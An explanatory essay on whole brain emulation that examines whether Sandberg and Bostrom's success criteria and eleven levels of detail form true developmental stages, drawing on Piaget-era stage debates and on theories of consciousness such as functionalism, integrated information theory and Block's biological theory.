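# Would whole brain emulation pass through discrete stages?

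## What is whole brain emulation, and what are its levels?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed way to copy how a brain works into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, then build a computer model from the scan and run it. The model should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Nobody has done this with a human brain. WBE is informally called "uploading", a name common in science fiction. According to *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000.

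Much of the later discussion starts from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The report contains two numbered scales. One lists achievements, from an inventory of the brain's parts up to the survival of a particular person. The other lists eleven levels of detail at which a model could represent a brain. Whether either list is a series of stages that a project would go through in order, as the numbering suggests, depends first on what the entries are.

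### Scan, model, run

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals out along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another. Many neurons signal in spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that a cell sends when its input passes a threshold. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, though some authors also use the word for a coarser map of the connections between brain regions.

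Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would first preserve it chemically. Most imaging methods do not work on a large block of tissue, so they would then cut the brain into pieces and keep track of which cells continue from one piece to the next. The thinnest axons can be 50 nanometres across or less, and resolving them takes imaging on a scale of about 5 nanometres.

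Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces each cell through the stack of images, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the parameters, the numbers that determine how each part responds. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this last step the hardest and the least understood. One of their examples is the "silent" synapse, which lacks a certain receptor and stays inactive until stimulation switches it on. It looks the same as a working synapse in electron micrographs, so even a perfect picture of the wiring would not show whether it is silent.

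To run the model, a computer stores the state of every part and applies local rules to update it from one moment to the next. The emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot, so that it can act. The working hypothesis is that this can succeed without anyone knowing how the whole brain produces thought. A complete database of the low-level parts and their rules would be enough, provided people understood brain function well enough to decide which data matter and to test the result.

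Recent accounts keep this outline but cover in more detail how to determine function. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also start from microscopy, and expect to get cells' functional properties from known links between structure and function or from additional types of scan. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, propose recording the living brain's activity before mapping its structure after death. The recordings would supply parameters that the wiring doesn't determine, and would later be used to test the finished model.

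### Simulation and emulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom take "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another program or machine. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

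They put the point more strictly in a footnote. Take a system with a state *x*, meaning everything about it that matters at a given moment. A rule *f*, its dynamics, turns the present state and the input *I* into the next state, and a second rule *g* turns the state into an output *O*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same series of inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. (The definition's wording is about outputs, but its inequality bounds the gap between the two states.) The simulation is an emulation if *F* is also the same rule as *f*. The definition allows any one-to-one relabelling of *X*, so a number in a computer's memory can stand for a voltage in a cell. A model that runs on a different inner rule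 and gives the right outputs only through the form of its output rule *G* is not an emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the person's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the person's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the person's brain, and many different inner workings could have produced the same pages.

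Taken literally, the strict definition is too demanding for brains. Two copies of a chaotic system drift apart if their starting conditions differ even slightly, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that as few as three neurons can form a chaotic system. They suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then be practically indistinguishable from one way the original brain might have continued.

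Deciding which properties to copy is harder. An emulation of an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and what the processor does to them, but ignores the currents in the circuits. Nobody yet knows what can safely be ignored in a brain, so any proposal for emulating one has to state a level of detail. Linssen and Koene use weather forecasting to explain why "level of detail" makes sense only for models that represent mechanisms. A forecast based on statistics from previous days may agree with one based on simulated air currents, but only the simulation can include more or less of the mechanism.

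### The success criteria

The first scale grades what a project has achieved.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects in the brain at a chosen size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain, sharp enough to relate structure to function |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each scanned object has one counterpart in the model |
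| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour typical of the species, including its capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
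| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role and be accepted in it, for example by doing a normal human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Survival: the emulation is the same person as the original, or a genuine continuation of that person |

Criteria 3, 4 and 5 are the core of the scale. An emulated dog that met only criterion 3 might show the brain waves of sleep and little else. At criterion 4 it would behave and learn as dogs do, and at criterion 5 its owner would recognise it as their own dog. In the limiting case, criterion 6a is a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original person cannot tell whether the answers come from that person or the emulation.

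Sandberg and Bostrom don't count criteria 1a, 1b and 2 as emulation, because nothing runs yet, but they regard them as important milestones that are useful in themselves. They also consider partial emulations, which cover only a subsystem or a small volume of the brain, important and useful, but they leave these out of the hierarchy, so a flawless working copy of the retina would have no number.

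*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* includes the last three criteria, 6a, 6b and 6c, for completeness. It calls them poorly understood and hard to test, and mainly confines itself to criteria 1 to 5. It also says it is unclear how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, or whether an emulation that met criteria 4 and 5 would also meet these three. The paper uses "person emulation" in two senses. Early on, the term means a mind emulation of one particular mind, which implies experience. In the list of criteria, it is another name for 6a, which requires only success in a social role.

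### The levels of detail

The second scale grades how much of the brain's machinery a model contains.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in high-level terms, in the manner of classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, wired together on a plan common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
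| 4 | Spiking neural network | The above, plus the firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | The above, plus the electrical state of the cell membrane: ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through), ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of metabolites (the small molecules of the cell's chemistry) and of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between cells) |
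| 7 | Proteome | The above, plus concentrations of proteins and how active the genes are |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The above, plus the way in which protein units fit together into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | The above, plus where those assemblies lie and the inner geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The above, plus the position of each molecule, or a mechanical model of all the brain's molecules |
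| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

The lower-numbered levels are coarser models. Level 1 contains no neurons, while level 11 includes detail smaller than molecules. Scientists tend to call coarse, abstract descriptions "high-level", so Sandberg and Bostrom add in brackets that their "higher" levels are the low-numbered ones. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before and adds something. The first two levels are different kinds of model, and a spiking network does not contain a "classic AI" program.

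Levels 4 and 5 come up most often in practice. A spiking model (level 4) may treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires. An electrophysiological model (level 5) usually divides the neuron into compartments, short stretches of the cell with roughly uniform voltage, and calculates the currents between them. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's estimates, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, are that simulating one millisecond takes about 5 arithmetical operations for the simplest spiking neuron and about 1,200 for a neuron with realistic ion channels. Dividing every neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations by a further 1,000 to 10,000.

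Computing demands thus rise steeply towards level 11, where they may become impossible to meet. The need for understanding rises towards the coarser levels. Basic mechanics is well understood, but nobody can write down what a brain area computes, which a level 2 model would require. A fine-grained model also needs enormous quantities of simple facts, such as the type and position of molecules, while a coarse one needs a small number of very complicated facts.

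### Two scales with one name

Sandberg and Bostrom use the word "level" both for their success criteria, which measure what a project has accomplished, and for their levels of detail, which describe what a model is made of. The two are easy to confuse because "Level 6" can mean either a model that includes metabolites or an emulation that can do a human job.

A simulation can have a definite level of detail and be as large as a human brain without copying anyone's brain. Izhikevich ran one in 2005 with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain. It needed 50 days to compute one second of activity. To save memory, the program generated connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. By the wording of the first table, the simulation does not reach even criterion 3, which requires a model of the objects in a brain database.

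When Muehlhauser interviewed Koene, he kept the two scales separate. He fixed the goal at criterion 6a, to leave aside consciousness and identity, and then asked what level of detail would be needed to reach it. Koene expected a range of levels within one emulation. Most data collection would be at a single level and go deeper in some places or at some times, though Koene called this "strictly a hunch". "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) had also allowed for such mixtures. It connects the two scales by assuming scale separation, which means that at some level of detail a model can leave out everything finer and still meet the higher criteria.

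### Where the scales came from

The Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to the event's web page, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), the institute invited experts from fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part, wrote in a blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Scientists as Parrots*, that about a dozen people came, most of them scientists who scan and model brains. He wrote that they were optimistic in discussion but worried about their funding when someone proposed a consensus statement on feasibility and rates of progress.

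Sandberg and Bostrom based their document on an earlier white paper and additions from workshop participants. They write that the workshop avoided philosophical issues "such as theory of mind, identity or ethics" because discussing them would benefit from a better understanding of the brain. The group therefore discussed the levels without an agreed account of what a mind is.

The eleven-level list is adapted from one that John Fiala, another participant, introduced during the workshop. In an informal poll that followed on what resolution WBE would require, most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two people thought coarser models might do, and two thought elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. These were the impressions of a small and sympathetic group, but they explain why the rest of the document concentrates on levels 4 to 6.

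An older diagram appears next to Fiala's list. It comes from a 1992 book by the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, and it arranges the parts of the nervous system by size, from molecules up to the whole system. An earlier version, in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?* by Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski, runs from molecules through membranes, synapses, neurons and circuits to maps and systems, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude. The diagram sorts anatomical structures by size, while most of Fiala's levels add further quantities to a model. For example, metabolites and proteins have separate levels in Fiala's list even though they mingle in the same cell.

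Churchland and colleagues wrote that the levels are "separable conceptually but not detachable physically", and that investigators impose each boundary with whatever techniques they have. The textbook chapter *Neuroscience* presents a seven-level version of the diagram and credits Sejnowski and Churchland with the remark that the divisions are somewhat arbitrary and serve the convenience of scientists. Fiala's list has a different design, so the remark does not automatically apply to it, but it is a fair warning about the tradition the list comes from.

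### A first draft

Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to regard the whole roadmap "only as a first draft", which others would update and correct. Koene, one of the participants, told Muehlhauser in 2014 that those involved pretty much agreed it had not been a roadmap, because it laid out no concrete plan for making WBE possible and feasible. Koene thought it dealt almost entirely with getting structural data and passed over system identification, the task of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Koene argued that one cannot settle questions about levels of detail without system identification. In 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that Koene founded, began a critical review with some of the original participants to prepare for an updated and corrected roadmap.

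The two scales have outlasted these doubts. Linssen and Koene still cited the eleven levels in 2025, though they called them "resolutions", which suggests progress less strongly. Zanichelli and colleagues kept the 2008 definition of emulation but drew up their own scales. A stage in the strict sense is a distinct phase that a process must pass through in a fixed order, as a caterpillar must become a pupa before it becomes a butterfly. A label just distinguishes one thing from another, and its number may reflect only the order in which someone wrote the list. Are the success criteria and the levels of detail stages in the strict sense, or only labels?

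## What would make the levels a real sequence of stages?

Psychologists argued for decades about whether children's thinking develops in stages, and in the process they worked out the criteria a series of steps must meet to count as stages. The literature on emulation does not use these criteria, so applying them to Sandberg and Bostrom's two scales means borrowing a standard from another field. A research project differs from a growing child, but most of the reasoning still applies because it concerns what a numbered order implies, whatever the numbers stand for.

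### Piaget's stages

The argument was mostly about the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who proposed four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, infants know the world by perceiving and handling it. Preoperational children can think about absent things but reason about them unreliably. Concrete-operational children, from about six or seven, reason logically about actual objects and events. The formal-operational stage begins at around ten to twelve, when children start to reason hypothetically.

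The best-known evidence for Piaget's stages comes from conservation tasks. An experimenter pours the liquid from one of two identical glasses into a glass of another shape and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Younger children say the glass with the higher level has more, and older children say the amounts are still equal. Piaget thought the older children had reorganised their thinking in a way that would affect how they did many other tasks. He also insisted that real stages were not "a product of subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker".

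### Five tests

A scale describes real stages if it meets five conditions:

1. The steps are distinct. Change is quick at the boundaries and slow in between, so a boundary marks something in the process and not only a line in somebody's list.
2. The order is fixed. Circumstances may speed the process up or slow it down, but they cannot rearrange it.
3. No step can be skipped.
4. Each step keeps what the earlier ones achieved.
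5. Something explains why the steps hang together, and there is evidence for it besides the steps themselves.

No author gives exactly this list. The requirement for an explanation comes from Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, and the rest is standard in accounts of Piaget. Piaget's own five criteria were slightly different: a constant order, a mental structure common to everything in a stage, the absorption of each stage into the next, a phase of preparation for what follows, and a series of increasingly stable plateaus.

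Stages can have a fixed order and still be skipped. Babies who crawl usually do so before they walk, but some never crawl. The condition that each step keeps the earlier achievements is stricter than the everyday idea of a stage, since a butterfly is a later stage of the same animal but has lost the caterpillar's jaws. This condition matters for a numbered scale of achievement because people assume that whoever has reached level 5 also has the achievements of levels 1 to 4.

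### Order that comes free

Many psychologists regarded a constant order, the same in every culture, as the best evidence for stages. Brainerd's main objection was that some orders are constant only because the later skill includes the earlier one. Multiplication, for example, is repeated addition, so a child cannot multiply without being able to add. If a researcher found a child who seemed to do so, the sensible conclusion would be that one of the tests was faulty. Researchers still have to explain how children come to multiply, but they don't have to explain why children learn to add first. Brainerd called such an order a "measurement sequence" and argued that many of Piaget's sequences were of this kind.

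The objection applies to the 2008 levels of detail because most of them are cumulative. By the table's definitions, a model that includes metabolites also includes membrane voltages, and this would be true even if brains had no natural levels.

Thomas Berndt, a psychologist at Yale, made two good points in a reply printed with Brainerd's article. First, the prediction is not completely empty, because children might master both skills at the same moment, which would count against separate stages. Second, whether B contains A depends on how the child does B. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables may be able to multiply before learning to add. Calling A a prerequisite for B therefore assumes a particular method of doing B, and another method may not require A.

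### What holds a stage together

Brainerd distinguished three uses of the word "stage". Some writers use it as a metaphor. Others use it descriptively, to divide a stream of change into convenient segments. These divisions are typically arbitrary, and several may be equally accurate. The third use is explanatory, and Brainerd required that an explanatory stage also have a cause that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour it explains. Otherwise the explanation is circular. For example, saying that a boy sucks his thumb because he is in the "oral stage" explains nothing if the thumb-sucking is the only evidence for the stage.

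One better case Brainerd gives is George Coghill's 1929 account of how salamander embryos begin to move. The embryos progress from simple muscular contraction to bending, coiling and then swimming. Coghill tied each step to events in the developing nervous system, which biologists can observe without watching the embryo move.

Piaget proposed that a stage is held together by its logical structure. In one of his problems, a snail crawls along a board while the board itself slides across a table. One can leave everything alone, reverse the snail, reverse the board, or reverse both. These four operations combine in a pattern called the Klein four-group, and Piaget reported that children do not solve the problem until adolescence. Brainerd replied that much easier tasks have the same pattern. In number conservation, an experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows of counters, which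 also makes four operations, and children solve it years earlier. So the pattern seems to describe the task rather than explain what is new about adolescents. Berndt was not convinced, because a child can answer the counter question by mentally undoing one change, whereas the snail problem requires using two kinds of operation together.

Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, thought the demand for separate measurement was too strict. Scientists explained a great deal with atoms and genes before anyone could measure either independently. He considered a weaker requirement, that there be at least two different kinds of evidence for the cause. He thought this was reasonable to ask of a sophisticated theory, but not of every explanation. The list above uses the weaker requirement because a theory of how brain emulation must proceed would have to be fairly sophisticated.

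Several things can improve together without forming a stage. In another reply, the psychologist Kurt Fischer reported a correlation of 0.88 between classification skills and shoe size in children aged two to seven. Both increase with age, but nobody would put them in the same stage. Computing power and the quality of brain scans may likewise improve over the same years without belonging to a common stage.

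### How Piaget's stages fared

The evidence went against the strong form of the theory. Brainerd accepted that sudden spurts separated by quiet periods would be a real sign of stages, but the studies found mostly smooth change. Some concrete-operational skills appeared before the stage should have begun, and others did not appear until it should have ended.

The predicted order did not hold up well either. Piaget had argued that children build the concept of number from two other abilities, classifying things and putting them in order. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, point out that most children pass number conservation by six or seven but do not grasp class inclusion (whether a bouquet of roses and tulips contains more roses or more flowers) until nine or ten. They also describe a study that followed 38 children. Thirteen passed class inclusion before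 conservation of amount, twelve passed it after, and thirteen passed both at the same time. Gelman and Baillargeon concluded that there was little evidence for major stages of Piaget's type, though there might still be stages within a single domain such as number. They added that Piaget had never claimed that all the abilities of a stage arrive at once, so low correlations between tasks do not refute him.

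John Flavell's 1971 article on the properties of stages was one of several works that made the criteria more precise. Berndt reports that Flavell suggested the theory could survive without simultaneous acquisition. Berndt thought the theory would then need other evidence that a stage describes a child's thinking in general. In 1982, Flavell listed reasons to expect both unevenness and unity in a child's thinking. He was more sympathetic to general stages than might be expected, concluding that development could look more stage-like "if only we knew how and where to look".

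By 1984 there was something like a consensus that children do not develop in stages "as traditionally defined" (Fischer and Bullock, 1984, *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*). Their behaviour changes gradually, they progress at different rates in different domains, and different children develop in different ways. There are weaker regularities, however. Within one domain, similar children often go through the same steps, and there seem to be a few periods of broad reorganisation between the ages of four and eighteen.

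Fischer and Bullock also noticed that whether a sequence is universal depends on how finely one describes it. They imagine a boy who first plays the role of father in pretend play, then adds mother, and finally has the father direct the mother. A girl starts with mother, adds father, and has the mother direct the father. The two children share no step when described in detail, but their development is identical when described as "one role, two roles, two related roles". Similarly, a vague enough description would make almost any two emulation projects appear to follow the same path.

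The psychologist Robert Siegler later proposed a different model, which he called "overlapping waves". In the textbook publisher Macmillan's summary, a child of any age uses several strategies, relies more on the advanced ones with experience, and sometimes discovers new ones. Siegler based the model on microgenetic studies, which observe children closely while they are learning. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, he thinks the familiar staircase of stages is a statistical illusion, produced by research that filters out variation to find the typical thinking at each age. If Siegler is right, a child often can't be placed on a single step. An emulation could be hard to place for the same reason if, as Koene expected, it modelled some parts of the brain in more detail than others.

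Still, some transitions may be abrupt. Van Der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development*, set out criteria for detecting a real jump, including spurts, test scores that cluster around two values, and unusually variable responses. They drew these from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden changes from smooth causes. In *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995) they applied it to conservation. A child's performance *X* settles at a value where

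*X*³ − *aX* − *b* = 0

and *a* and *b* depend on the child's cognitive capacity and on how misleading the task looks. Take *a* = 3. When *b* lies between −2 and 2, the equation has three solutions, two of which are stable. If *b* rises slowly from −3, *X* creeps up to −1. As *b* passes 2 the lower state vanishes, and *X* leaps to about 2. If *b* then falls, *X* stays in the upper state until *b* passes −2. This delay is called hysteresis, and it is hard to explain if performance simply follows its causes.

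Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledged that Piaget's stages were no longer dominant, but said their experiments generally confirmed his account of this one transition. Their model also complicates the test of distinctness. An emulation's behavior could improve suddenly even if data or computing power grew steadily, but such a jump would not by itself mean that the whole scale consisted of stages.

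### Three weaker readings

A scale that fails as a sequence of stages can still be useful. On the most modest reading, its entries are milestones, points people choose because reaching them is worth noticing.

Someone saving for a house might set milestones at £1,000, £5,000 and £10,000. These help with planning and morale, but they are not stages. The balance grows by small deposits, and the pace doesn't change at £5,000. An inheritance could take it from £800 to £12,000 overnight, skipping the levels in between. Nothing about money makes £5,000 a natural unit. The order is fixed, and £10,000 includes £5,000, but only because of arithmetic. The scale therefore passes two of the five tests even though it doesn't describe how people save.

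A scale may also be an order of difficulty, in which later entries are usually harder. The order describes averages, so it can hold even when few individuals follow it. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a 1966 study in which Ellin Kofsky ranked a set of classification tasks by difficulty, but only 27% of the children individually fitted the ranking. For emulation, such an order would help in guessing which goals will take more work, but a particular project could still reach a harder goal first.

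The strongest of the weaker readings is a chain of technical prerequisites, in which each step requires the one before it. This fixes the order, but only for a given method, as the memorised multiplication tables show. A prerequisite also doesn't have to remain in the finished result. Builders need scaffolding to put up a tall wall, but they take it down afterwards.

The choice between these readings matters in practice. Brainerd was worried about school curricula based on Piaget's stages, which followed the rule that children should never be taught anything beyond their current stage. That rule might be sensible if the stages were natural groupings, but stages that were only descriptions gave no reason to hold a child back. A funder who refused to pay for work on one level of emulation until another was complete would be relying on the same kind of assumption, and would need to show at least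 that the levels form a chain of prerequisites.

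## Do the levels rest on any theory of mind?

The levels do not come from a theory of mind, meaning an account of what it takes to have a mind. Such a theory could supply the independent explanation that real stages need. If having a mind depended on some feature of the brain, and each level of detail brought a model closer to reproducing that feature, the level numbers would measure progress towards a mind.

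### The objection

The objection runs as follows:

1. The boundaries between the levels of detail follow physical size and the habits of modellers.
2. A scale of progress towards a mind would have its boundaries at whatever matters for having a mind.
3. Nobody has shown that the two sets of boundaries coincide.
4. So a step along the scale need not be a step towards a mind.

No published work seems to make this whole argument about the 2008 scales, though several contain parts of it. The closest is the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's article *Everything and More* (2022), which argues that how much detail an emulation needs depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Koene's *From Structure to Self* (2025) makes the related point that the tests for a finished emulation also depend on assumptions about the mind. Koene describes the assumptions behind WBE as broadly functionalist.

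The first premise is well supported. Sandberg and Bostrom give each level a characteristic size and time scale, which determine how sharp the scan must be and how short the simulation's time steps must be. They use the levels to estimate costs, and use those costs to estimate the earliest date when someone could afford each kind of emulation. Boundaries between kinds of model suit that purpose well. Level 1 is a partial exception, because "classic AI" treats thinking as operations on symbols, as does the classic computational theory of mind.

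Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, offer a scale of the other sort, which helps with the second premise. They define the "critical level" as the coarsest description of a system that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. A coarser description groups together systems that differ in consciousness, and a finer one adds irrelevant detail. Their scale has five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the self-maintaining organism, and the organism together with its surroundings. They include a level only if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the next coarser level cannot express what that theory needs. They write that the difference between levels is "not one resolution dial". Metabolites and proteins have separate entries in Fiala's list, but neither marks a boundary in theirs.

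The eleven levels are not eleven degrees of mind, whether or not consciousness depends on how detailed the model is. Levels 4 to 10 are cumulative, so if consciousness depends on something in the list, a sufficiently fine model will include it. One step then makes the difference, and any further detail is irrelevant. If consciousness depends on something other than detail, no step makes the difference.

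### Where the theories would draw the line

Most of the relevant theories concern phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to see red or feel pain. Their supporters did not have Fiala's list in mind, so the placements below are inferences from what each theory requires.

| View | Coarsest level of detail that could be enough |
|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Any, if the behaviour is right |
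| Coarse functionalism | 1 or 2 |
| Global workspace theory | 1 or 2 |
| Fine-grained functionalism | About 4 to 6, or finer if smaller parts of the cell matter |
| Integrated information theory | None on a conventional computer |
| Biological theory | None on any non-biological machine |
| Quantum theories | 11, or none if the physics is uncomputable |

Functionalism is the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever the states are made of, just as anything that pumps blood around a body can be a heart, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. One argument for functionalism comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A behaviourist, who equates mental states with patterns of behaviour, has to say that they feel no pain, while a functionalist can point to inner states that register the injury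 and cause a desire for it to stop.

Functionalism usually goes with multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical states can produce the same mental state, so that a creature with a silicon brain might have beliefs. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that criterion 6b, conscious experience, assumes multiple realizability.

Functionalists disagree about how finely to describe the roles that define mental states. On a coarse version, a belief is roughly a state that is caused by perception, serves as a premise in reasoning, and combines with desires to produce action. A program made of a few large modules could have such states without simulating neurons. On a fine-grained version, the roles that matter belong to small parts such as neurons, and a model needs a counterpart for each one.

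In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a shared workspace and is broadcast to all the other processes. Mandelbaum points out that no neural detail is essential to this theory, so a coarse model could in principle have a workspace. A project might still use a spiking model, but only because nobody knows how to program the specialised processes directly. The theory also suggests a boundary that the success criteria lack, between deep sleep and waking activity. Criterion 3 accepts either as a success, but a workspace theorist would expect the two to differ greatly in consciousness.

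Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the causal power that a physical system has over itself. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of this power is lost when the system is split into parts in the way that loses the least. Chandaria and colleagues describe an example from 2024 in which a network of four on-off units has a Φ of about 391, while a computer built from 117 units gives exactly the same outputs but has a Φ below 6.

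The example shows only that matching outputs are not enough, because the computer uses a different algorithm from the network. In the 2008 terms, it is a simulation, not an emulation. Supporters of IIT go further. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) deny that a computer simulation would be conscious even if it included the biophysics of every relevant synapse, axon and neuron. They argue by analogy that a simulated star does not bend space-time around the machine. They suspect that the computer itself would break down into many tiny systems of low Φ, partly because each of its circuits connects to few others. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that the program makes no difference to this, even if it simulates a human brain flawlessly.

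So on IIT, a level 4 model and a level 11 model running on the same conventional computer would have equally little claim to consciousness. Different hardware could change that, but none of the eleven levels describes the hardware. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious as people are. These conclusions depend largely on IIT's requirement that causes be physical. Chandaria and colleagues sketch a variant that applies Φ to the abstract organisation of a program, and on that variant a faithful emulation could be conscious.

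Some theories tie consciousness to quantum effects in the brain. In the best-known version, the physicist Roger Penrose argues that consciousness exploits physical processes that no computer can calculate, and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff locates them in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. The usual objection is that quantum states in the brain break down too fast. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these states last between 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, while the relevant neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation, and more recent reports of quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature remain contested.

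Sandberg and Bostrom write that a full quantum-mechanical simulation of every particle in a brain (level 11) would plausibly suffice even if "quantum mind" theories are correct. This is reasonable for theories with computable physics, but not for Penrose's, because even level 11 would leave out the uncomputable physics he thinks the mind depends on. They also note that quantum limits on scanning might be a bigger obstacle at this level than computing power.

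Embodied theories count the body, or its interaction with its surroundings, as part of the mind. Mandelbaum does not think this is a serious obstacle, because anyone able to copy a brain could surely give it an artificial body and some objects to interact with. This reply works less well against the view that consciousness depends on an organism's effort to stay alive, because a simulated body with a low heart rate dies only if someone programs it to.

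### Chemistry, biology and the wiring diagram

Mandelbaum asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce someone's personality, intelligence and experience, and if so, whether the result would be the same person. The article assumes that the mind is physical, to make the case for emulation as strong as possible, and compares three theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory are both functionalist and therefore favorable to emulation. On higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has another thought about it. On the biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness arises from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical signals and requires the brain's particular hardware.

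Block's main argument comes from an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. After the letters vanished, a cue picked out one row, and people could report three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four letters from the whole display. They therefore seem to have seen all twelve letters but had access to only about a third. Block concludes that experience "overflows" access, which would refute any theory that equates consciousness with availability for report. Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Block also argues that only the biological theory can explain why it is so puzzling that brain states feel like anything. Mandelbaum doubts this because the biological theory leaves the same puzzle.

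The article also cites evidence from neuromodulation, chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many similar substances. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and drugs can cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome.

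A functionalist can reply that these chemicals are among the parts whose causal roles matter. Mandelbaum calls this position "subneural functionalism" and argues that it leaves supporters of emulation with a dilemma. If subneural functionalism is true, they need far more data, perhaps down to the last molecule, and emulation loses its main attraction, that engineers could copy a brain without understanding all of it. If the biological theory is true instead, multiple realizability fails for consciousness, and more data will not help. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live theories, not that it is true.

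Mandelbaum argues that consciousness matters even if the aim is just to have many capable minds at work. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings may have no motivation to do anything. Many philosophers also think that a creature cannot have beliefs without desires, so these uploads may lack beliefs too. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. They would do no better as a route to immortality, because the wiring diagram leaves out much of what makes one person calm and another energetic, and a sluggish copy of a lively person might not be that person.

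The evidence about neuromodulators is strong, but it counts against a bare wiring diagram, not the 2008 levels. Level 5 already includes "modulation states", and level 6 adds neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum moves quickly from the connectome to molecule-for-molecule copying, although most of Fiala's list lies between them. Subneural functionalism would therefore require a particular point on the scale, quite possibly within levels 4 to 6, the range most people at the Oxford workshop favoured. The biological theory is more damaging because no entry on the list can satisfy it.

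Hanson, who had taken part in that workshop, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He finds three claims in the article and calls two of them true but long known. One is that nobody can be sure an emulation would be conscious, but he says people have never been sure of this about anyone but themselves. The other is that emulation becomes harder as it needs more detail. He says every discussion he had seen in over three decades allowed for this, and almost everyone expected to need more than the pattern of connections.

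Hanson rejects the third claim, that unconscious emulations would be useless. By definition, an emulation has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so employers could select, train and reward it exactly as they would the person. They already manage their present employees without knowing, or needing to know, whether those employees' motivations are real or fake.

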